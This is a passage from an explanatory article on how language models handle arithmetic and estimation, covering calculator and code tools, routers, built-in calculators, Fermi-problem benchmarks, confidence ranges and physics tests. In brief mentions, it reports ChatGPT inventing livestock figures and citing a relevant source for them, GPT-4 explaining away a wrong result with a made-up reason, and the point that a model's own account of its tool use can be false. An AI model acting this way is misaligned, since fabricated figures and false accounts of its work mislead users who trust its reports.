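| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 numbers | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 numbers | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 numbers | 1 in 540 steps |

One error in 9,800 steps is impressive for work done entirely with learned weights. But at that rate, GPT-5 could still get the total wrong for one list in five at that length, on a task that any spreadsheet does perfectly. Writing out the steps made errors rarer but did not guarantee a correct total at any length.

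### When a step is wrong

People often give a model a solution that someone else has started or another program has produced. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested how 13 models cope when such a solution contains a fault. They took school word problems, wrote the first part of each solution and had each model finish it.

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. The supplied solution added 42 and 14 to make 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27, but the correct answer is 28. On a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, corrected it and got the right answer.

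A second kind of change altered the units. In one problem, Larry jogs for 30 minutes on each of eight days, and the total must be given in hours. The supplied solution gave the correct total, but in seconds (14,400). The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a sound partial solution.

| Model | Arithmetic error | Changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 |
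| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 |
| GPT-5.2 | −7 | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1 | −3 |

Larger models were much better at recovering from arithmetic errors, but all 13 models, large and small, lost between 1 and 33 points when units were changed. A wrong sum is easy to notice by redoing it. Redoing the calculation doesn't reveal a changed unit, because 8 × 30 minutes does equal 14,400 seconds, so the reader has to compare the unit with the question.

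The evidence that changed units harm large models is weaker than the pattern suggests. Each score comes from 100 problems, and of the 13 drops with changed units, only those for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini reached the loosest level of statistical significance that Aravindan and Kejriwal used. They also warn that many questions don't name a unit. When a question is only about how long something takes, an answer in seconds may be correct and still count as wrong. A few such questions could account for small losses in every model.

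### Following a procedure, and paying for it

These results are evidence against the claim that a learned network can explain a procedure but can't carry one out. GPT-5 looked up and added more than two thousand numbers in one reply, and its training data could not have contained every such list. Zhang objects that written steps are only a workaround. That may be fair for direct answers, but people also need paper for long multiplication, and we don't conclude that they can't follow the method.

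A weaker version of the claim still holds. Networks follow procedures with a small error rate that never reaches zero, and they make more errors when the notation is unfamiliar. Better training can reduce both problems, as it has since 2021. But however often a fallible model checks its own work, it can't guarantee a correct result the way exact computation can.

Written steps also make arithmetic slow. Liu and colleagues' models used an average of 2,702 tokens for each decimal addition, although no number had more than ten digits. GPT-OSS-120B used 115 tokens to add two single-digit numbers. At 100 tokens a second, the average decimal addition would take 27 seconds, while an ordinary processor can do about a billion additions in one second.

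Written steps take many more tokens as the numbers get longer. Dalton chose the Instruct version of Olmo 3 because the token use of the version built for longer reasoning grew faster than the number of digits, until its replies became unmanageable. For multiplication, the method itself causes much of the growth, since doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the number of single-digit products. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a million of these products. Even at ten tokens each, a model writing at the same speed would need more than a day.

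## What does a calculator or a built-in exact module change?

An ordinary program can correctly multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in a fraction of a second. To use one, a language model needs a way to send it the problem and get the answer back. Developers have put that connection outside the model, in front of it and inside it, and different errors remain in each case.

*OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues, 2024) uses a word problem that is good for comparing the designs. Mike has 30 video games, six of which don't work, and he sells the others for $85.53 each, so he earns (30 − 6) × 85.53 = $2,052.72. To get this right, a system has to work out that it should subtract the six broken games from the 30, and then multiply 24 by 85.53 correctly.

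### Writing a request for a calculator

In the simplest design, the model writes the calculation as ordinary text and separate software runs it:

1. The model writes (30 − 6) × 85.53 in a form that the software recognises as a request.
2. The software pauses the model and evaluates the expression.
3. It adds the result, 2052.72, to the text.
4. The model continues from there and writes that Mike earns $2,052.72.

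Using a calculator requires nothing new in the network. In an experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a model could either solve a problem directly or write the word "CALCULATOR" followed by an expression, whose value became its answer. GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc*, an early experiment, used only prompts. GPT-4 was first prompted to write out relevant calculations instead of answering the question. For a quantity growing by 30% a year, it wrote a formula for the doubling time, and Python returned 2.64 years. A second prompt repeated the question and included the calculation and its result.

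Training can also teach a model when to call a tool. Toolformer, a 2023 method, has a language model insert tool calls into its own training text. The developers then keep the calls whose results make the rest of the text easier to predict. *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) describes a similar process.

### GPT-4 with two plug-ins

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 would support plug-ins, and Wolfram released one for Wolfram|Alpha the same day. In July, OpenAI added Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 write and run Python. That summer, Davis and Aaronson tried both on 105 science and mathematics problems they had written, and reported the results in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023). Ernest Davis is the Marcus collaborator who found the flaw in Alexander's test, and Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who was then on leave at OpenAI.

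| Problem set | Score with Wolfram plug-in | Score with Python plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical problems with arbitrary details | 8.25 | 10 |
| 53 problems that need no calculation | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| 20 numerical problems of more natural interest | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 out of 53 on the problems that require no calculation. One of these problems asks whether Joe and Beth can each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. They can, because the lake is long, but GPT-4 answered no with each plug-in.

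Davis and Aaronson call the absolute scores meaningless because they chose the problems arbitrarily. They are confident that the plug-ins made GPT-4 much stronger, but they ran few tests without the plug-ins. Their close reading of the replies is more informative than the scores.

One problem in *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023) asks how far Stirling's approximation, a formula for estimating factorials, is from the true value of 10! (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1). GPT-4 wrote a few lines of Python and correctly answered 30,104.38. With Wolfram|Alpha it was also right, though three of its six queries failed. With no plug-in, it set up the formula correctly but calculated its value as 476,881 instead of 3,598,696, so its final answer was about a hundred times too large.

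Exact arithmetic did not help when GPT-4 used the wrong formula. In one problem, it had to find how high an aeroplane must be before someone on board could notice 10 degrees of the Earth's curvature. The answer is about 98 km. GPT-4 used the formula for how large the Earth looks from a distance, and Wolfram|Alpha correctly evaluated it as 66,728.02708816265 km, more than ten times the Earth's radius.

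Using Python, GPT-4 concluded that a plane would save no time by flying through a straight tunnel from New York to Tel Aviv. The true saving is about 50 minutes. Its code calculated the tunnel's length with a formula for distance along the Earth's surface, so both routes came out the same length. GPT-4 called the result surprising, then attributed it to the Earth not being a perfect sphere.

The same kind of error caused most of the failures on the hardest set, the 32 arbitrary problems. GPT-4 with Wolfram|Alpha scored zero on 23 of them, and Davis and Aaronson attribute 19 of those failures to a misunderstood problem, a wrong analysis or a wrong formula.

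GPT-4 also had trouble working with Wolfram|Alpha. It queried Wolfram|Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it can give the date without any plug-in. When Wolfram|Alpha returned a probability as an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits on each line, GPT-4 did not estimate its value or request a decimal. Some queries were pointless, such as one that supplied the formula F = ma and asked for F.

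At other times GPT-4 did calculations itself when it should have used a plug-in. It calculated several years of compound interest without running code and got the wrong answer. It also once treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

### Adding with Python

Long addition is a purer test, because the prompt already contains the calculation. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the ability to run code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and nearly all its errors disappeared. The remaining errors occurred because the model didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

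A model can miscopy a correct result from Python because the result comes back as text, which the model's learned weights have to reproduce one token at a time in the reply. Software could avoid this by showing the user Python's output directly.

Running code also takes far fewer tokens than working through a calculation at length in text. GPT-4o with Code Interpreter averaged about 54 tokens per problem in Dugan and colleagues' arithmetic test. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that reasoning models without a tool needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

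### Sending the question straight to a solver

If models sometimes fail to use a calculator when they should, a separate program, called a router, can decide when to use one. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen, 2026) describes a router built for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The router sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to three exact solvers, and word problems to Phi-4-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters.

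The router replaces each word or symbol in a question with one of 12 labels, such as "command", "number", "operator" or "narrative word", and checks the sequence of labels against patterns learned from 40 labelled examples. "Calculate 24 × 85.53" becomes command, number, operator, number, which is an arithmetic pattern, so the question goes to a calculator that answers in about a millisecond. The story about Mike's games would go to the language model, which has to do the multiplication itself.

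Sadhu and colleagues tested the router on 100 new questions, 25 of each type. They compared it with two systems in which Phi-4-mini itself decides what to compute. One writes a Python program for every question, and the other is a tool-calling agent that chooses among the same solvers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
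|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 512 tokens for word problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Router, up to 30 tokens for word problems | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Generated programs | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |

The gap of nearly 40 points between the first row and the last exaggerates the benefit of routing. The agent had to reply with a single tool call, which left no room for written steps on word problems. The router's own score on them fell to 12% when it was limited to 30 tokens. Without the word problems, the agent averaged about 77% against the router's 100%. The agent often failed to call the logic engine, and some of its algebra calls were malformed.

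The systems had similar scores on arithmetic alone. A score of 96% means one wrong answer in 25, so this test can't establish that routing does sums more reliably than generated programs.

The questions were also easy to tell apart, because they came from existing datasets with very different formats. An earlier version of the router with hand-written rules sorted them perfectly too. That version answered only one question wrong, in which Allan buys 60 cannoli to add to his 40 and then buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The expected answer subtracts 40 from the 60 he bought. Phi-4-mini reasonably subtracted it from all 100, and its arithmetic was correct.

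### A calculator inside the model

Calling a tool uses tokens, and running code written by a model is a security risk. Dugan and colleagues avoided both by attaching a calculator to Llama 3 that can supply a number in the middle of a sentence. They left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained two small additions that take its internal vectors as input. One selects from ten operations, including the four basic ones, square roots and sines. The other is a switch that determines, at each token, whether Llama or the calculator supplies the next piece of text.

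In Mike's problem, Llama wrote that he had 30 − 6 working games, and later "24 x 85.53 is". At that point:

1. The switch selected the calculator.
2. The first addition chose multiplication.
3. An ordinary program passed on the last two numbers in the text, 24 and 85.53.
4. The calculator's answer, 2052.720, went straight into the sentence.

Llama then continued generating text as if it had written the number itself. The copying problem almost disappeared, although Llama sometimes added extra digits to the end of a result. Dugan and colleagues prevented this by inserting line breaks and a full stop after each result.

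The system got all 9,000 single calculations right, to between two and five decimal places. GPT-4o with Code Interpreter got three of 1,800 wrong. But the calculator could take only two numbers at a time, so it couldn't evaluate 3 + 5 + 7. A larger version that could do up to three operations at once scored 96.1% on three-operation expressions.

Dietz and Klakow put their calculator deeper inside the model, after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It reads the digits and the operation from the internal vectors, calculates by fixed rules and writes the result back into the vectors of later tokens. The remaining layers turn the result into text. Llama doesn't have to write a request, and no program has to extract the numbers from the text.

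The fixed rules make training harder. Ordinary training requires working out how a small change to each weight would affect the answer, which isn't possible through a calculator that accepts only whole digits. Dietz and Klakow therefore had to label every training example with the correct numbers and operation, and train the reading part on those labels.

Dietz and Klakow's system scored 98% to 99% on a test of the four basic operations with numbers of up to five digits. The calculator is exact, so the remaining errors presumably come from reading the problem or writing the result. The system performs one calculation per question, and they tested it only on simple phrasings such as "What is 892 − 8?". Mike's problem would need two calculations, and they left word problems to future work.

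A more recent attempt, described in Videla's draft *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, has had limited success. The draft reports reading the operation and the numbers from the internal vectors of an unmodified Llama with 8 billion parameters, but does not claim to have made the model an exact calculator. In the Hackaday article *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly*, Posch (2026) says that the project "sort-of worked" but counted as a failure.

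Sketchpad is unusual because its learned weights do the calculating and still come with a guarantee. Checking every possible input to a single step covers problems of every length. Mohsenvand also proves that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee for networks in general if each step can read the earlier ones, as happens when a model writes out its steps. The guarantee applies only to the hardware and number format used in the check. In an early version, compressing the weights to 4 bits turned some clearly correct outputs into clearly wrong ones. Sketchpad is also slow for a calculator, typically taking two seconds for a sum of up to 20 digits and seven seconds for a division.

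### The errors a calculator leaves

Dugan and colleagues ran the same models with and without exact computation, which helps separate calculation from the rest of problem-solving. The word problems with awkward numbers resemble Mike's, with prices such as $85.53, while ordinary school problems mostly involve easy arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with code | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with calculator |
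|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single calculations | 39.5% | 99.8% | 14.0% | 100% |
| Word problems, awkward numbers | 96.2% | 89.5% | 57.3% | 98.2% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 96.1% | 94.0% | 79.8% | 73.5% |

Exact computation removed nearly all the errors on single calculations. It also let Llama solve problems with awkward numbers, where the model could plan a solution but not carry it out. On ordinary school problems, Llama made few errors that a calculator could correct, and its score fell by about six points. Dugan and colleagues attribute the drop to the switch that controls when the calculator is used. Llama often wrote phrases such as "5% of this gives", which require more than one operation, and the switch sometimes activated the calculator anyway.

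GPT-4o did worse on the awkward word problems when it could run code. Only 200 problems per test were run with code, but the drop is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Access to exact arithmetic evidently doesn't guarantee a better answer, even for a model that can already solve the problem.

Mohsenvand separately measured how often the model sets up the right calculation. The conversational version of Sketchpad did so for 98.3% of expressions embedded in text but only 92.8% of word problems. Exact arithmetic can't fix the other 7%, because the calculation itself is wrong. Training for conversation also lowered accuracy on 1,069 fresh school problems, from 54.9% for the original model to 49.1%. Accuracy also fell on problems where the model didn't use the sheet, so Mohsenvand attributes the drop to weaker reasoning over several steps.

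These results support Hammond's prediction that models with tools would make few arithmetic mistakes and mostly fail by not using the tool or by giving it the wrong calculation. They also show a smaller group of errors that he didn't mention, in which the tool returns a correct result but it doesn't make it into the model's answer.

### What happens by default

A chatbot asked for a sum may or may not use a calculator. Posch wrote in June 2026 that a well-written chatbot can detect a request for arithmetic and pass it to a separate program, but named no product that always does so. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with and without code execution show that the software around a model matters as much as the model. When a company builds a service on a model, code execution may not be switched on.

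Many tests, including Ni's and *The ORCA Benchmark*, don't report whether models used tools, so it's hard to infer from published scores whether models use them by default. Visible code with its output is better evidence of tool use than the model's own account, which can be false.

### Is a model with a calculator a hybrid?

Marcus argued in July 2025 that a language model that runs Python is hybrid AI, and that its success vindicates his position. He is right about where the digits come from, because when a model hands Mike's problem to a program, the program multiplies 24 by 85.53 by explicit rules and the learned weights don't affect the product. Sadhu and colleagues' results also support him. Adding an arithmetic solver raised their system's arithmetic score from 48% to 100% in one step, and they point out that tuning normally brings smoother improvement. But the jump was so large partly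 because a small model had to answer within 30 tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol used extensive working, it made very few errors that a calculator could have prevented.

The main objection is that the network hasn't changed. It writes a request one token at a time, like any other text, and learns to do this through ordinary training. With four examples in its prompt, Mohsenvand's model used the sheet in 81% of the cases that called for it. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that rose to 99%, and nobody had to write a rule for recognising those cases. This objection is also right, and it concerns the part of the system where most of the remaining errors occur.

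A model with a calculator is therefore a hybrid system that relies on tuning to use the calculator well. That supports Marcus's claim that explicit rules are valuable, but it doesn't show that neural networks need a new design, because an ordinary transformer can write (30 − 6) × 85.53 for the calculator to evaluate.

Evidence for the stronger claim could only come from systems that build explicit rules into the network or use them to control it, and so far that evidence is mixed. Dugan and colleagues' built-in calculator made Llama's arithmetic nearly perfect but made its answers to school problems worse. Sadhu and colleagues' router chose the right solver every time, but it only had to distinguish four types of question that look very different. The language model still does any calculation that appears inside a story.

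## How accurate are models' physical estimates?

Marcus had good reason to allow no partial credit for multiplication, but a test of physical estimates has to allow some, because sensible people can start from different assumptions and get different answers.

### Marking an answer that can't be exact

In Science Olympiad contests, an estimate of the right order of magnitude gets full points and loses a third of them for each order of magnitude by which it is off. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, turned this into a continuous score:

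score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(estimate ÷ reference)|)

The reference is the answer that the makers of the test accept, and the part between the vertical bars is the error in orders of magnitude. If the reference for the air in the earlier classroom example is 290 kg, the scores are:

| Estimate | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 290 kg | none | 1 |
| 580 kg | 2 times too high | 0.90 |
| 29 kg | 10 times too low | 0.67 |
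| 2,900 kg | 10 times too high | 0.67 |
| 290,000 kg | 1,000 times too high | 0 |

Anything worse than 1,000 times off also scores 0, so a bad estimate and an absurd one can get the same score. Different patterns of error can produce the same average. A model that is exactly right on half the questions and 1,000 times off on the rest averages 0.5, and so does a model that is off by a factor of about 32 every time. A correct answer can even score 0 if its units differ from the reference's. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so an answer of 8 must be converted before it is compared with a reference in seconds.

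### No better than always guessing 1,000

Kalyan and colleagues built two sets of Fermi problems. REALFP has 928 real ones from websites, quizzes and olympiads. SYNTHFP has 10,000 artificial ones, which a program made by putting about 500 objects into 12 templates such as "How many of these fit in one of those?". Each problem comes with supporting facts and a short program that calculates the reference answer from them.

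One question asks how many litres of water a school uses each week. The supporting facts are that a week has 7 days, a student uses 18 litres a day and the school has 516 students, so the program multiplies 7 × 18 × 516 and gets 65,016. The researchers set three tasks with such questions:

1. The model gets the question and exactly the facts it needs.
2. It gets the same facts mixed with irrelevant ones, 20 in all.
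3. It gets only the question.

They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, for each task. It could either give a number directly or write a program for ordinary software to run. These are its best scores on the real questions:

| What the model received | Direct answer | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Only the facts it needed | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Those facts among irrelevant ones | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Only the question | 0.21 | 0.04 |

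A score of 0.21 means the estimates were off by at least 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of more than 200. Answering 1,000 to every question scored 0.22. A simple network that predicted a number from the wording of the question reached 0.32.

Fine-tuning on the artificial questions helped mostly with other artificial questions. After this training, T5 scored 0.84 on new artificial questions without being given any facts, but only 0.13 on the real ones.

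Some of T5's few good scores were luck. When asked how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment, it multiplied 10,000 people airborne by "around 10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000. This scored 0.98 because the reference answer is 85,090, even though the reasoning made no sense. For the number of jelly beans in a bucket, T5 used a reasonable method, dividing the volume of a bucket by the volume of a bean, but it got both volumes badly wrong and answered 10 instead of about 5,600.

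### Better models, doubtful references

Later models did better without fine-tuning. In *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025) gave three models 556 of the REALFP questions without the supporting facts. The plainest of their three levels of prompt had no instructions, the second was more structured, and the most detailed also explained how the answer would be judged.

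| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Most detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.418 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.466 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.439 | 0.469 | 0.460 |

All three were far ahead of T5, but better prompts helped little. GPT-4 gained 0.034, about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues also report that models do better on clear, concise questions, such as what fraction of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, than on vague or unusual ones. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 0.500 on the clear questions and 0.353 on the others. The figures for GPT-4 and Llama are inconsistent. Their overall scores should lie between their scores on the two groups, but nearly equal those on the harder group, and some are slightly lower. The finding is plausible, but only the GPT-3.5 figures are consistent with it.

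Sentinel's benchmark page *REALFP* (May 2026) reports a much higher score. A frontier model that showed its reasoning averaged 0.606 on all 557 test questions. Its median score was 0.737, so on a typical question it was off by a factor of about six. The average is lower because some answers were very far off.

The model did worst on quantities below 1, with an average of 0.391, and best on those between 1 and 1,000, with 0.671. Above a billion, it averaged 0.530. The number of steps in the reference solution hardly mattered. The model scored 0.602 on questions with at least five steps and 0.608 on those with one or two. In an estimate, a quantity that is too high can partly cancel another that is too low, unlike the errors in a long sum.

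Sentinel doesn't name the model, so nobody can repeat the run or tell whether a newer model would do better. The questions have been public since 2021, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. Sentinel warns that some reference answers are wrong, including one from the wrong physics formula, and that no reviewer had yet gone through the low scores.

The best-documented results from 2026 are for smaller models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found that 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters came within a factor of about three of the reference answer on only 12% to 34% of REALFP questions. An audit in the same study flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Even if Sentinel's model had scored 0 on all the flagged questions and deserved full marks, its average would rise only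 to about 0.66. Unless the audit missed many more, wrong reference answers explain only a small part of the shortfall.

A perfect average isn't realistic, though, because two reasonable estimates can easily differ by a factor of three, and an answer that far from the reference loses 0.16.

### Do models know how wrong they may be?

An estimate that is off by a factor of six can still be useful if it comes with a wide enough range. Someone planning a project can work with "between 100 and 2,000 tonnes", but a confident "300 tonnes" is dangerous if the true figure is 1,800. Researchers test whether a model's ranges are wide enough by asking for them at a stated level of confidence. If a model gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage.

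A second set of questions, from Sentinel (2026), shows that a range can look careful and still be wrong. One question was what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The unnamed model estimated the canyon's volume well, at around 4,000 cubic kilometres. But it put annual concrete production at 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes, which is about right for cement alone, a small part of concrete.

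The model's 90% range ran from roughly 0.02% to 0.09%, while the reference answer is about 0.28%. In its reasoning, the model first chose a wider range of 2 to 8 billion tonnes, then narrowed it in the final calculation. Neither range included the real figure of nearly 30 billion. Its central estimate was about six times too low, which would earn 0.74 under Kalyan and colleagues' formula, a fairly typical score.

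*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested ranges on a larger scale with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 Science Olympiad questions whose answers are powers of ten. Small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave ranges at several levels of confidence. On average, their 99% ranges contained the reference answer only 65% of the time.

The models also barely changed their ranges when asked to be more certain. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers compared the ranges it wrote with ranges taken from the probabilities it gave to each possible power of ten:

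| Confidence requested | Coverage of written ranges | Coverage from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The second method did much better, so GPT-4o-mini had more information about its own uncertainty than it put into words. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it had access to only part of its range of possible answers, leaving out the extremes. This explanation fits the flat coverage, but they present it as an assumption and don't test it directly.

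Wrong reference answers may exaggerate the problem. One of the paper's sample questions is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 10¹³. The state covers about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny is 19 mm across, so the answer is closer to 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave an accurate, narrow range would fail that question. But about a third of the reference answers would have to be wrong to account for the whole gap.

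Newer and larger models are still overconfident. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for population statistics such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting.

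*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had models search a collection of earlier articles and then forecast numbers in the news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. Coverage was better here, but none of the 11 models reached the 90% they were asked for. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 had 75.3%. Most models covered more than 80% of values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

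These two tests aren't about physical quantities, so their exact figures may not apply to Fermi problems. But the tests cover several kinds of estimate and many recent models, and the errors are all in the same direction.

Extra reasoning greatly improves long arithmetic, which takes only careful work, but it made little difference to these estimates. It may not recover a statistic that the model doesn't know. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent gain across models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of 23.6% at the low reasoning setting and 22.9% at the high one, while GPT-5.2's error fell from 70.6% to 37.3%. *QuantSightBench* found that the high setting raised coverage by two to seven percentage points for three models and slightly lowered it for GPT-5.1.

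Overconfidence is easier to correct than bad estimates. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the reference answers fell outside the models' ranges on half of the questions, then widened the ranges on the other half to match. The widened ranges contained the reference answers almost exactly as often as requested, which was more often than before. Hobor and colleagues got similar results with a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width. The central estimates stay as wrong as before, but users get a better idea of how much to trust them. The method needs many similar questions with known answers, which someone asking a one-off question doesn't have.

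### Worth about five data points

Coverage shows whether a model's ranges contain the true value as often as they should, but not how informative those ranges are. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured this second quality by comparing models' estimates with small samples of real data. It used 178 averages and proportions from databases on jobs, company finance and health, often for groups so specific that the answer is unlikely to appear in any text. One example is the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

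The model had to describe its belief as a probability distribution with a central value and a spread. The researchers judged the central value by comparing it with the average of five random cases from the real data. If people's weights have a standard deviation of 20 kg, for example, the average weight of five random people has a standard error of about 9 kg.

Most models had average errors at least as large as those of this five-case method, and some had considerably larger ones. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the five-case method on 74.3% of the health questions, 50.8% of those on company finance and 37.0% of those on jobs. When the method used 30 cases, o4-mini was more accurate on 37.8% of the health questions and 8.7% of those on jobs.

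That can still be useful, because five data points can be expensive to collect. Adding o4-mini's estimate to a small sample usually gave a better result than the sample alone. But Renda and colleagues found only a weak link between models' confidence and their accuracy, so a narrow range doesn't reliably indicate a good estimate. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and statistics about people and companies may be harder to recall than the density of air.

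### Research physics with the numbers supplied

Models are very good at physics when a problem specifies what to calculate. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Raju and Netrapalli, who proposed the model of accumulating errors described earlier, coordinated the project.

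The problems supply much of what an estimator would have to assume. In one, the task is to calculate how fast axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light inside a solid, given the strength of the interaction, the properties of the material, the speed of the axions and two possible masses. The answer is a pair of numbers that a program can check.

Five models worked on the problems without human hints, once with web search and once without. They could write and run code both times.

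| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. It failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and no other model solved that one either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones.

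Each model attempted the problems only once, so small differences between scores mean little. Some of the specialists also used AI to work out their solutions, and Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked that way.

Other tests from this autumn support the result. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest models correctly answered more than 95% of 75 problems in quantum field theory, though their written reasoning didn't always justify the answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-mark leading physics tests and found marking errors, as well as scores that were already close to the maximum.

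The contrast with Fermi problems suggests that today's best models have little trouble with the physics or the calculation in an estimate. A model that can adapt a research method to a new problem can presumably divide a volume of concrete by the volume of a canyon. Models probably have more trouble choosing the quantities and assumptions that the question leaves out. The need for memory doesn't by itself distinguish the two kinds of problem, because many of the research problems also depend on formulas from the literature, which the leading models could usually reproduce without web search.

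But the comparison can't prove where the errors come from, because too much else differs. The REALFP scores come from an unnamed model in May and from older or smaller ones, while GPT-6 Astra came out in September and could run code. Specialists checked the physics solutions when Astra's answers differed from them, but Sentinel's model lost points whenever its answer differed from a faulty reference. A fairer test would give one current model the same Fermi problems with and without the facts they need, as Kalyan and colleagues did with T5 in 2021.

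## Would exact computation cure bad estimates?

An estimate has three parts: the quantities that someone recalls or assumes, the formula that combines them, and the arithmetic. To estimate the mass of air in a classroom, for example, someone multiplies the room's length, width and height by the density of air and gets 288 kg. Exact computation guarantees only the arithmetic, so it can't correct a wrong quantity or formula.

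When the formula only multiplies and divides, errors add up in orders of magnitude. For an estimate of the form q₁ × q₂ ÷ q₃:

log₁₀(estimate ÷ true value) = e₁ + e₂ − e₃ + a

Each e is the error in one quantity and a is the error in the arithmetic, both in orders of magnitude. An arithmetic slip of 1% makes a about 0.004. A quantity that is ten times too large contributes 1, more than 200 times as much. Arithmetic errors can also be large. GPT-4 without a plug-in calculated a factorial approximation nearly eight times too low, an error that a calculator would have prevented.

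### From Chicago to Tokyo

One of the questions that ChatGPT got wrong for Wolfram in 2023 was the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. The quantities are the two cities' coordinates: 41.88° N, 87.63° W for Chicago and 35.69° N, 139.69° E for Tokyo. Going the short way round, their longitudes differ by 132.68°. The shortest route over a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and this formula gives the angle θ that the arc covers, as seen from the Earth's centre:

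cos θ = sin 41.88° × sin 35.69° + cos 41.88° × cos 35.69° × cos 132.68°

The right-hand side is 0.38946 − 0.40993 = −0.02047, so θ is 91.17°, or 1.5913 radians. Multiplying by the Earth's mean radius of 6,371 km gives about 10,140 km.

The coordinates and the formula are both known. Any atlas lists the coordinates, and an error of a whole degree in one of them would change the answer by at most 111 km, or about 1%. The difficult part for a model that answers directly is the trigonometry, so an exact engine solves the problem. Wolfram argues that a network can't get the distance between two cities right by generalising from other pairs, because the task needs an algorithm.

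Even this answer isn't quite exact. A reader commented that Wolfram's post shows two different results from Wolfram|Alpha for the distance, 6,296 and 6,313 miles (10,133 and 10,160 km). Such small differences can come from measuring between different points in the cities or from allowing for the Earth's slight flattening.

Wolfram|Alpha also contains a large collection of checked data. When Wolfram asked ChatGPT about livestock in Turkey, ChatGPT made up figures and named a relevant source for them. Looking up the real figures helped, whereas perfect arithmetic would not have. His examples therefore support two remedies, exact computation and reliable facts.

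### Filling the Grand Canyon

The question of how much of the Grand Canyon a year's concrete would fill needs more judgement. Sentinel (2026) starts from the world's production of cement, the powder that binds concrete together:

1. The world makes about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement a year.
2. A cubic metre of concrete contains about 0.3 tonnes of cement, so that is enough for 13.7 billion cubic metres of concrete.
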